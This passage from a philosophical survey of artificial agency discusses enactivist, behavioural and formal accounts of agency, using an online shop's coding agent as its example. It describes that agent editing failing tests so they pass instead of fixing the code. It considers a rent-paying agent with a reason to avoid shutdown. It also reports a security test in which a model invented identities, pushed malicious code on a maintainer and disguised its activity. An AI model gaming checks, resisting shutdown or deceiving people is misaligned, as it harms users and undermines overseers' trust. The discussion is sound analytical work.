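Somebody has to choose the observables and the tolerance, just as the designer in Russell and Norvig's textbook has to supply a performance measure. Floridi and Sanders leave the tolerance to human ethical judgement. The method usefully makes that choice explicit but gives no guidance on how to make it.

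A high number also doesn't show who caused the harm. The overcharging began with a programmer's typing error, and it would have continued if the agent had done nothing. Holding the agent accountable for the 200 euros requires comparing what it did with what it could have done.

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for the good or evil it causes, but it is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing. Oedipus, who killed a man without knowing it was his father, is accountable but not responsible. A search-and-rescue dog can likewise be the source of a good action, even though it treats the search as a game.

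The traditional requirements for moral agency are stricter. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* describes two, the capacity to choose one's acts freely and knowledge of right and wrong. A person who becomes helplessly violent because someone else has injected them with a drug fails the first. Floridi and Sanders could answer that these are conditions for responsibility, and that it is still worth identifying the source of a harm when nobody deserves blame. Floridi recommends modifying, isolating or deleting harmful software, much as antivirus programs repair, quarantine or delete infected files. He compares this to building higher banks along a river, which nobody regards as punishing the river. But a developer can repair a coding agent without calling it a moral agent, just as engineers can raise the banks without calling the river one.

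### Designers, users and human goals

In 2006, the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems are part of the moral world but are not moral agents. She held that a computer system has intentionality, since it is directed at certain results, but that this intentionality comes from the people who design and use it. For example, if an email filter with hand-written rules discards a job offer, it does so because of its designer's idea of junk mail and a user's decision to switch it on.

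A trained model is a harder case. The company that trained the shop's agent may have rewarded passing tests because it wanted correct programs. If the agent learned to change the tests, that habit came from the company's choice of reward, though the company did not intend it.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to return attention to the designer. They compare how a user and a designer see a program whose behaviour is controlled by a table. If the program can't modify the table, it may look like a moral agent to the user, but the designer can see how it differs from a human being. They conclude that this program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They then consider a program that can rewrite its whole table, is capable of a kind of learning and intentionality, and meets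 Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They argue that its designer still has strong moral responsibility.

The shop's agent falls somewhere between these cases, because its weights stay fixed while it works but its notes can change. It also has several designers. One company may have trained the model and another written the harness, while the developer supplied the instructions. Floridi has pointed out that teams build software partly from other people's components, and that others maintain it later, so it may be impossible to trace a fault to particular people. That makes it difficult to assign responsibility, but it isn't evidence that the program is a moral agent, since a bridge can also collapse without anyone being able to find out whose mistake caused it.

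In *Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence*, Popa (2021) accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals autonomously. But Popa argues that they rely on human goals and values built into their design, so they can't be morally responsible, and that responsibility should be assigned by looking at how people designed and deployed the system.

This answers whose goal the coding agent pursues, but the answer works better when the agent succeeds than when it fails. When the agent corrects the shipping charge, its goal clearly depends on the developer's. When it changes the test, it achieves something neither the developer nor the company wanted. Popa could reply that the edit counts as a failure only because people wanted something else. That reply explains how to judge the edit, but a developer who wants to predict the next one still needs to know what the agent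 learned to pursue.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has since argued that AI is a new kind of agency rather than a new kind of intelligence. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, quotes his claim that people have separated successful action from any need to understand or reflect. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a more recent lecture, shows that he still holds this view. It describes AI systems as solving problems and shaping outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

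Chai and Railton instead treat agency and intelligence as closely connected. An agent can learn by acting, because the result may differ from what it expected. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved as its developers removed human input. A coding agent that runs a test after each edit also gets information it could not get by reading the code alone.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Chai and Railton apply the word "intelligence" to flexible problem-solving, while Floridi reserves it for something that involves understanding. A coding agent that tracks down an unfamiliar fault clearly solves a problem, but its success doesn't settle whether it understands the fault. Floridi's claim that it succeeded *without* understanding also needs evidence, and a definition of agency that leaves out understanding can't provide it.

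The first of Van Lier's two objections to Floridi's thesis is that ChatGPT needs a person to write suitable prompts and correct its answers. Van Lier therefore regards the person and the model as a collaborative agent, an idea taken from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. This agent has some intelligence because it includes an intelligent human being. The argument suits a chatbot whose user checks every paragraph, but it is weaker for a coding agent that works for hours from a one-sentence prompt, which may be the only human contribution.

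The second objection is that Floridi and Sanders define an agent so broadly that the term includes earthquakes and adds nothing to the idea of a cause. This is unfair to their three-criteria definition, which they introduced because their first description was too abstract. But van Lier also proposes a worthwhile alternative, following the philosopher Helen Steward, in which an agent is something that things can be "up to". For example, a hungry animal can't choose to do without food forever, but it can settle when to eat, which way to go and how fast.

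Van Lier makes this more precise with Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability". People who know an agent can usually predict roughly what it will do, but it can always depart from the pattern. The pattern depends on what kind of thing the agent is, its history and its surroundings. Van Lier applies this to laboratories in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. These laboratories work independently, but within such narrow limits that one could also call them highly automated. Van Lier leaves the question open, both for these laboratories and for language models.

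When the developer tells the coding agent to make the failing tests pass, the agent can correct the code, change the test, or stop and report that it is stuck. It usually follows familiar patterns, but two runs from the same prompt may differ, perhaps only because the program chooses words at random. If an engineer fixed the random numbers, the same prompt would always lead to the same edit, and it would be strange if that setting could stop the program from being an agent.

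Van Lier claims only that it makes sense to call a system an agent if things appear to be up to it, not that anything truly is. But appearances depend on the observer. To a developer watching the agent, the choice between the code and the test may appear to be up to it, but not to an engineer who has all the random numbers. Van Lier's alternative therefore has the same problem that Floridi and Sanders's definition had with MENACE.

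### From a threshold to a profile

At any one level, Floridi and Sanders's criteria give a yes-or-no answer. Several later writers have instead described how much a system has of each of several features. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, chose four that they associate with increasing agency in software, without trying to define agency in people:

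- Underspecification is how far a system can achieve a goal without precise instructions about how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far it affects the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

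*The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses these features to explain why agents pose risks that chatbots don't. A chatbot may write malicious code, but a person usually has to run it, whereas an agent can attack a website directly.

The philosopher Leonard Dung uses five dimensions. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency as a point in a space with one axis for each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four graded dimensions to draw up "agentic profiles" for different kinds of system, from narrow assistants to highly autonomous general-purpose agents. Their aim is to help people govern these systems. Chai and Railton's seven capacities also form a profile. The lists overlap, but not completely:

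| Feature | Chan and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness |
| Independence | Underspecification | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Effects on the world | Directness of impact | Efficacy | Efficacy | – |
| Planning | Long-term planning | Planning | – | Planning and self-monitoring |
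| Learning | – | Part of autonomy and planning | – | Learning |
| Choosing what to do | – | Part of goal-directedness | – | Representation, expectation and decision-making |
| Acting for reasons | – | Intentionality | – | – |
| Range of tasks | – | – | Generality | – |

All four lists include goals and some form of independence, but entries in the same row may differ slightly in meaning. For example, underspecification concerns how detailed the instructions are, while Dung's autonomy also concerns whether a system can start acting without instructions.

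### Three systems on Dung's dimensions

Dung distinguishes minimal from higher levels on each dimension. A system is minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps to predict, understand or control it, as Dennett would say. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state. At a high level of goal-directedness, a system works out the value of an action from the results it expects, rather than acting from habit, in which it has learned a value for the action itself.

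Psychologists tell these apart in animals by making an outcome less valuable. For example, they can put an animal off a food it has learned to work for and see whether it keeps working. A developer could try something similar with the coding agent. Suppose that correcting the code has an 80% chance of making the test suite pass, while changing the test is certain to work. If a pass is worth 10 to the agent, correcting the code has an expected value of 8 and changing the test has an expected value of 10, so the agent changes the test.

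The developer then tells the agent that the shop is about to discard the test suite and cares only about correct charges. A pass is now worth 0 and correct charges are worth 10. Correcting the code still has an expected value of 8, assuming the same chance of success, but changing the test has a value of 0. An agent that calculates these values should switch to correcting the code at once. An agent acting from habit would change the test again, because its stored value for doing so would still be 10. Here too, though, a switch might only mean that the message had triggered a different habit.

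Dung's other four dimensions are:

- Autonomy: at a minimum, the system can start acting by itself. At a high level, it also relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designers built in.
- Efficacy: the system's behaviour affects the world without help from anyone else. Effects on a virtual environment, or under human supervision, count as low efficacy.
- Planning: the system has learned that some results are worth achieving because they lead to others. Longer plans earn a higher score.
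- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and then endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

Dung gives a chess engine as an example of minimal goal-directedness. The other ratings below come from applying Dung's definitions to a thermostat, a chess program with hand-written search rules, and the shop's coding agent.

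| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess program | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most | Minimal | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | Minimal, since it switches on the heating by itself | None, if someone has to start each game | Waits for an instruction, but learned most of its behaviour |
| Efficacy | High, since it warms a real room unaided | Low, since its board is virtual | Low if a person supervises its edits, higher if they go straight to the shop |
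| Planning | None | None | Some |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

The chess program's low planning score is surprising, because the program may search many moves ahead. Dung requires that sensitivity to later results be learned, arguing that planning contributes to agency only if it is flexible. A program that had learned through self-play would therefore score higher even if it made the same moves. This distinction might matter to someone who wanted to teach the programs a different game, though not to someone playing against them.

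Intentionality is the hardest dimension to rate for the coding agent. Dung adopts a demanding account of belief, which requires a system to be able to combine the same information with different goals and revise it when it gets new evidence. The coding agent may meet the first requirement. If it learns that 50-euro orders ship for free, it can use that fact to correct the code, write a help page or answer a customer's complaint. Its capacity for reflection is more doubtful because, although it can criticize its own reasons in writing, its written reasoning may leave out what really influenced it.

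### What a profile can do

A profile can show where two similar systems differ. Suppose two shops use the same model, but one requires a person to approve each edit and the other sends edits straight to its customers. Their agents differ in efficacy but may otherwise be alike. If the second shop is worried about its agent, it can therefore start by requiring approval, without trying to change the agent's goals.

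Dung also applies the dimensions to the risk that an AI system might try to gain power over people. A system without goals would have no systematic reason to try, and one that can't plan would probably fail. If a system needs people to start it or carry out its actions, they can withdraw their help. But Dung adds that the system might deceive them or find ways to become more independent, so low scores for autonomy and efficacy don't remove the risk.

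Profiles are less useful for ranking systems overall. Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The coding agent scores higher than the thermostat on planning, but if a person supervises its every edit, it scores lower on efficacy than a thermostat that warms a real room, so by this rule it does not have more agency. One could avoid this result by denying that the thermostat has a goal, since Dung thinks a system without goals scores zero on every dimension. The comparison would then depend entirely on whether it is useful to attribute a goal to a thermostat, which philosophers have disputed for decades.

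Because Dung never adds the scores into a total, this partial ranking answers some of Timaite and Castelle's objection that agency doesn't come in amounts. Researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness numerically, but even a good measure of one dimension wouldn't determine how to weigh that dimension against the others.

It is also unclear why these dimensions belong together. Dung defends the five by their usefulness and their fit with earlier theories, and leaves open whether they capture the real nature of agency. Dung treats four of them as conceptually independent, apart from their shared need for goals. This lets the account describe many kinds of system, but little then explains why all four are features of *agency*, or why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality should not be a sixth dimension.

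Chai and Railton give a better answer by calling their capacities a "functional kind", meaning that the capacities together let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing conditions. A system must represent its surroundings and value something before it can expect one action to turn out better than another. It also needs expectations before it can learn from being wrong. Even a sponge larva, which can't plan, has enough of these capacities to swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef.

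This explains why the capacities would be useful together, and why evolution might have produced them together. Engineers can separate them, by giving a system elaborate plans but no ability to learn, or by letting it learn but not act. Chai and Railton's account explains what such a system lacks, but it doesn't determine how many of the capacities an agent needs.

A high score on all these lists also doesn't make a system responsible for what it does. Dung deliberately leaves moral agency aside, and a system could pursue long-term goals very effectively without knowing right from wrong. Brey suggests that future robots may be able to deliberate about moral questions but will probably still lack important features needed for full moral agency.

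Chai and Railton think society could nevertheless hold AI agents accountable, as it already does corporations. A corporation has no single mind or moral emotions, but a court can fine it or break it up, and a regulator can withdraw its licence. Accountability therefore doesn't require a humanlike mind. But a corporation owns property and has managers who can change its policies to avoid another fine. The shop's coding agent owns nothing, so if a court fined it for overcharging customers, somebody else would have to pay.

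## Agency grounded in living organisation, from 2009

A bacterium dies if it runs out of food, but a fine would not hurt the shop's coding agent, because the agent needs nothing that money buys. Enactivists consider this difference central to agency. They are philosophers and cognitive scientists who think minds arise from the way living things keep themselves alive.

These theories start from autopoiesis, or self-production, an idea that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains it with a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. These fold and assemble into working parts, including the membrane, but only if the fluid inside the cell stays within narrow limits. The membrane keeps it within those limits by controlling what enters and leaves, and also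 lets in the food that the metabolism needs. If one of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. A candle flame also sustains itself for a while by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does not make its own wick.

### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde built a definition of agency on this idea in *Defining Agency* (2009). They thought that most existing definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, relied on words like "action" and "goal" that themselves needed explaining. Those definitions shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm (a standard it can meet or fail to meet). Barandiaran and his colleagues drew three conditions from this description and required an agent to meet all of them.

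The first condition is individuality, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. An office worker can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but that boundary exists only for the worker. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary because it makes its own membrane.

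The second condition is normativity, which means that a system can fail at what it does, as an animal can fail to find food. A planet doesn't meet this condition because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The norm must come from what the system needs to keep existing, not from an observer's opinion of how well it is doing. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions because they serve no norm.

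The third, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to regulate its exchange with the environment. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother does the regulating. Barandiaran and colleagues found this condition hard to pin down. An agent can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Statistics on which side influences the other don't help much either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in nearly the same way. Their solution, in slightly simplified notation, was:

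dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for some period T

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the system changes some of those conditions, p, for a time. The diver's leg muscles change the conditions from solid ground to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of the state. Floridi and Sanders had the same problem with the beads in MENACE's matchboxes.

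### Swimming towards sugar

The standard example of an agent in this work is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Suppose it swims in a straight line for 3 seconds if the sugar is getting stronger and for 1 second if it is getting weaker, then sets off again in a random direction. If half its runs go towards the sugar and half go away from it, the bacterium makes 2 seconds' worth of progress for every 4 seconds of swimming. It registers only whether the concentration is rising or falling, and it needs no map.

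The mechanism that steers a bacterium toward sugar is hardly more sophisticated than a thermostat. But the sugar feeds the metabolism that builds the bacterium's membrane and the flagella it swims with, whereas a warm room does not build or maintain the thermostat.

| System | Marks itself off? | Norms from its own needs? | Regulates its exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, it makes and repairs its membrane | Yes, it starves without food | Yes, it turns less often as the sugar rises |
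| Thermostat | No, a factory made it | No, somebody set the dial | It switches the heating, but only to match the dial |
| Coding agent | No, companies made the model and the harness | No, it loses nothing if it fails | Partly, since it chooses its tool calls but waits for an instruction |

Bacteria also make mistakes. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some sugar-like chemicals that it can't use as food. This is much like the coding agent changing the expected shipping charge from 0 to 5, since both get a signal without what normally comes with it. But a bacterium that keeps doing this will starve, so it has failed by its own standard. When the agent changes the test, customers lose money and the shop may lose customers, but the agent loses nothing, so on the enactive view the edit is a failure only by other people's standards.

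Adler's finding is also awkward for the enactivists. Barandiaran and colleagues require the whole organism to drive an action, and the bacterium in their table swims in a way that depends on its metabolism. But at least some of *E. coli*'s sensing works whether or not the chemical feeds it, which makes that sensing more like a reflex, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) addresses this gap by separating the processes that set an organism's norms from those that make it follow them. It studies how the two fit together in a simulated metabolism joined to a mechanism for climbing gradients.

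### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same test to language models in *Transforming Agency*, using GPT-3 as their main example. They conclude that the models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

A language model does not meet the individuality condition because it neither produces nor repairs itself, and running it leaves it unchanged. It is hard even to say whether the individual would be the text passing through, the fixed weights, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

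A language model fails the normativity condition because people chose the error measure used to train it, and a running model is in no danger if it does badly. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in models' failure to notice their own mistakes unless asked, when they can often find them. This is weaker evidence than it was, because coding agents now routinely run the tests, find that an edit has broken something and repair it without being asked. It was never very good evidence, since a bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical doesn't notice its mistake either.

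The evidence that a model meets the third condition is mixed. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then it moves towards the next word in a way they compare to rolling downhill. But each word it adds changes the prompt, so it can partly reshape the slope. Memory files, plans and tools let it reshape the slope more. A harness therefore brings a model closer to meeting the third condition, but not the other two.

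Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks" rather than an agent. An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations unsupervised, but it doesn't set its own norms. They use "task" for anything that a person does as an action and a machine does as an operation, such as correcting the shop's faulty comparison. The model's output looks purposeful because the model learned from text by people who had purposes, and because later training kept it within bounds that people accept.

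Barandiaran and Almendros criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistics, because this overlooks how much the models change what humans do. They use the term "midtended" agency for cases where a person's intention forms partly outside their head, in the exchange with a machine that is generating text of its own. This happens when a programmer accepts a suggested line of code as just what they meant to write.

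### What matters, and to whom

Suppose the online shop's program has 2,000 files, and the agent needs three of them to repair the shipping charge. There are about 1.3 billion possible sets of three, too many to try, so the agent has to pick out what is relevant before it can solve the problem. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that every organism can do this and that no algorithm can do it completely.

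They distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, somebody has already defined every piece and move. In a large world, any number of things might matter, and many clues are vague or misleading. What matters also depends on the organism. A single-celled paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but water is like syrup to the paramecium, which has to drill its way through, while the porpoise needs a body shaped for a liquid that flows. In this sense each organism "enacts" its own world, which gives the enactive approach its name.

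Solving problems by calculation leads to an infinite regress, according to Jaeger and colleagues. A program needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a limit to its search, but setting that limit is a further problem, which needs a limit of its own, and so on. Rules of thumb don't help, because a system first has to recognise which kind of situation it is in. Organisms do cope, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they must be doing something other than calculating. The researchers trace this ability to need. A living thing can fall apart, so some things are good or bad for it, and it attends to those.

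The regress shows that calculation can't justify every choice about what to consider, but something other than calculation can end the regress. Evolution gave the bacterium a sensor for sugar without the bacterium working out that sugar was relevant, and training could similarly give a model a tendency to open the right files. Jaeger and colleagues add that no general definition covers everything that might be relevant in every situation. That is probably true, but a program may not need one, just as AlexNet could recognise pandas without a definition of a panda.

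*Realize What Matters* (2026), by other researchers, uses the theory to derive computational principles for organising very large amounts of information. It keeps the claims that relevance depends on the task and emerges through continued interaction. Jaeger and colleagues could accept this, since they allow that programs can mimic part of what organisms do. But if every success counts as mimicry, it's hard to see what result could count against them. Jaeger's earlier paper made a more testable claim, that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous and ill-defined problems. Coding agents now deal with such problems every day, starting from instructions as loose as "make the failing tests pass".

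The point about need still holds, because the shipping code is relevant to the developer's request but not to anything the agent needs. However, this restates the normativity condition, which doesn't depend on any claim about what algorithms can compute.

### Norms from training, or from paying the rent

One reply is that the three conditions define only one kind of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues largely accept this, since they call their subject "minimal agency" and don't expect the definition to fit every legitimate use of the word. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes their definition as the most widely used enactivist formulation, and places enactivism at the opposite end of the debate from views like Floridi's, which judge agency by behaviour. A coding agent could lack agency in the enactive sense and still pursue goals in Dennett's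 sense.

Another reply is that training can supply norms, just as natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to seek sugar. Jaeger answers that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. This answer is incomplete, because many human norms come from outside too. Barandiaran and colleagues accept social norms as a person's own if the person has internalised them and is affected by meeting or breaking them. The better answer is that, wherever the norms came from, a bacterium falls apart if it stops finding food, whereas a model's weights are a file that stays the same however well the model performs. The company might withdraw a poor model, but good work doesn't build or repair a model in the way that food repairs a cell.

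This answer is harder to apply to people, because a hunger striker acts on a norm that threatens the body. Enactivists reply that habits can also sustain themselves, since acting on a habit strengthens it, and that a person's habits together form an identity that the person tries to maintain. Barandiaran and Almendros use themselves as an example: they struggle over a sentence because they want to be good philosophers. Reinforcement learning is a little like this, since outputs that earn reward become more likely. But the developers decide what earns reward, and once training ends, the agent's edits no longer change its weights.

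The hardest case for the enactivists is a machine built to keep itself running. Imagine an agent that takes on paid programming work and rents its own server:

- Its work earns money.
- The money pays for the server.
- The server runs the agent, which does the work.

Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. They say explicitly that the processes need not be chemical. This loop seems to qualify. If the agent looks for more work whenever its balance falls, it also regulates its exchange with its surroundings to stay in existence, and so counts as an agent if the definition is read literally.

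Jaeger would disagree. Engineers separate software from hardware so that any program can run on any machine, but a cell has no such separation. Its genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding into shape, a physical process that the genes don't spell out. The rent-paying agent also makes neither its chips nor its electricity. But a kitten can't feed itself either, and no animal makes everything it needs, so anyone who requires self-production has to say how much is enough. The agent's existence also looks less precarious because someone could save a copy and restart it years later, but laboratories can freeze bacteria and revive them years later too.

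Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also contrast AI systems with a bacterium and deny that current systems have even basic agency, but they allow that future ones could be agents without being conscious. The online shop has little reason to want such an agent, because one that had to earn money to pay for its own running might put a better-paid job ahead of the failing test, and it would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

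### A threshold that leaves out life

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold for agency that a machine could meet without being alive or conscious. Three factors must shape an agent's actions: its accessible history (what it has itself learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings), and its environment. Its actions must in turn change these factors. A designer may supply its first goals, but it has to develop new ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack anything it finds.

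Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil compare two systems from 2023. In the first, Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town, Smallville, with characters run by a language model. Each character stored its experiences, periodically summarised them and planned its day. When the researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, it invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters meet the threshold, though only inside the simulation. They think the second system, Coscientist, which designs and runs real chemistry experiments, does not meet it, because it has a fixed set of four tools and starts afresh after each job. They suggest that a system with Coscientist's access to the world, the Smallville characters' memory and the ability to make new tools would be a serious candidate for agency.

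The shop's coding agent is already close to that description. It has a notes file, it can write small programs for its own use, and its edits change the code it will work on next time. It is harder to say whether it forms new goals. Suppose it notes on Monday that two other tests fail at random, and on Tuesday, while doing an unrelated repair, it sets out to fix them. Nobody asked for that, but one could call it part of a standing aim to be helpful, just as the monkey is arguably still looking for food. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't say how far a goal must be from the original ones to count as new.

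Their threshold gives nearly the opposite results to the enactive one. They exclude single-celled organisms, including the bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent, because these organisms' responses seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what the individual has learned. A coding agent with a good memory may meet their threshold but not the enactive one. If so, the developer could end its agency by deleting its notes.

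### Long tasks

When Barandiaran and Almendros wrote, agents built on language models often went wrong on tasks with many steps. They imagined one baking a cake with 98% accuracy and still putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. They left open whether such systems could even operate "as if" they were agents. Coding agents now finish long tasks with little supervision, so in programming, at least, such systems can operate this way.

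This doesn't refute their main claim, which is about where norms come from. A flawless repair does no more to keep the agent in existence than a botched one. Equally, a bacterium that never finds sugar is still an agent while it is looking.

But because no performance could refute the enactivist claim, it also predicts very little about what a system will do. Fourie describes a cyber-security test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed. While pursuing its assigned goal, the model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Enactivists may be right that nothing was at stake for the model, but the maintainer still needed protection from it.

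## Measuring goal-directedness, from 2018

Anyone who has to guard against a model like Mythos 5 needs to know how strongly it pursues a goal and what it will do to achieve it. Dennett's intentional stance is meant for such predictions, but he never explained how to calculate whether it suits a particular system. Since 2018, several groups of researchers, most of them with members at Google DeepMind, have tried to formalize the stance mathematically.

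### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description lists how a system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever serves it best. A computer works out how well each kind predicts the observed behaviour, then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting probabilities in the light of evidence:

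P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions, taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions, taken together. The formula assumes that both kinds of description were equally likely before the behaviour was observed.

Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is a very short description.

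Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description was a table that gave a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. With 24 combinations and four moves, there are about 280 trillion such tables. An agent description gave the triangle one of the balloons as its goal. Both kinds of description allowed for some mistakes.

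When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent descriptions and about 1 in 77 million under the device descriptions. Both figures are small because any exact path is unlikely, but the first is about 940 times the second, so the probability that the triangle was an agent came to 99.9%.

| What the triangle did | Probability that it was an agent |
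|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Over 99.9% |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned towards another | Over 99.9% |
| Ran in circles | Almost 0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Almost 0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 8% |

The result for the triangle that changed direction depended on the researchers' choice to let agents switch goals now and then. Without that allowance, the device descriptions would have predicted the path better than the agent descriptions. The 8% for random movement is also easy to misread, because both kinds of description predicted it badly and the formula allows only those two options.

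Orseau and colleagues accept that observers who start with different lists of goals and devices can therefore reach different answers about the same triangle. Others have made the mathematics more permissive. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that a theory of agency should cover thermostats even if they only behave as if they were agents. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), points out that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

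### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A company that learns that its customers care more about price will change its prices, but a rock blocking a pipe won't adjust to a wider pipe. The paper objects that a method which considers only what a system actually does could mistake the rock for an agent, because a rock that happens to be the right size may block the pipe as effectively as something that wanted to stop the water.

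In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. Either change makes left the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to the left is an agent on this definition. A mouse that keeps choosing right is not, even though it was just as successful before.

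Experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If they made its position irrelevant to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means. A developer could similarly separate a goal from a habit by having the harness restore the original tests before every run, so that edits have no effect, and seeing whether the agent still edits them.

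By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process would adapt to a different world but the finished system would not. Butlin also appealed to the training history but concluded that the finished system is an agent.

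Language-model agents fit neither description neatly. Their weights stay fixed, but they may behave differently as soon as a developer uses the prompt to tell them about a change. To that extent, such a system could count as an agent even when considered apart from its training process.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents and goals, but only if every agent learns about each change and responds optimally. A coding agent that misunderstands a message about the restored tests might keep editing them for that reason alone.

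### A score for a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis that it is pursuing that outcome predicts its decisions better than guesswork does:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

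D is a decision, n is the number of options, and m(D) is the probability, under a model m, of the option the system took, given what the system had observed. Σ sums over all the decisions, and E averages over the system's actual behaviour. Each model m describes a system that pursues the goal with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible, with randomness measured by entropy. The researcher tries every degree of success and keeps the model that predicts best, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

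The simplest case is a mouse that can smell whether the cheese is to its left or right and moves once. Cheese is worth +1 to it and no cheese −1. The models give each option a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's value and β is the degree of competence. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has β = log 2, which gives the two moves values of 2 and ½, and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Using natural logarithms, its average score is

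0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

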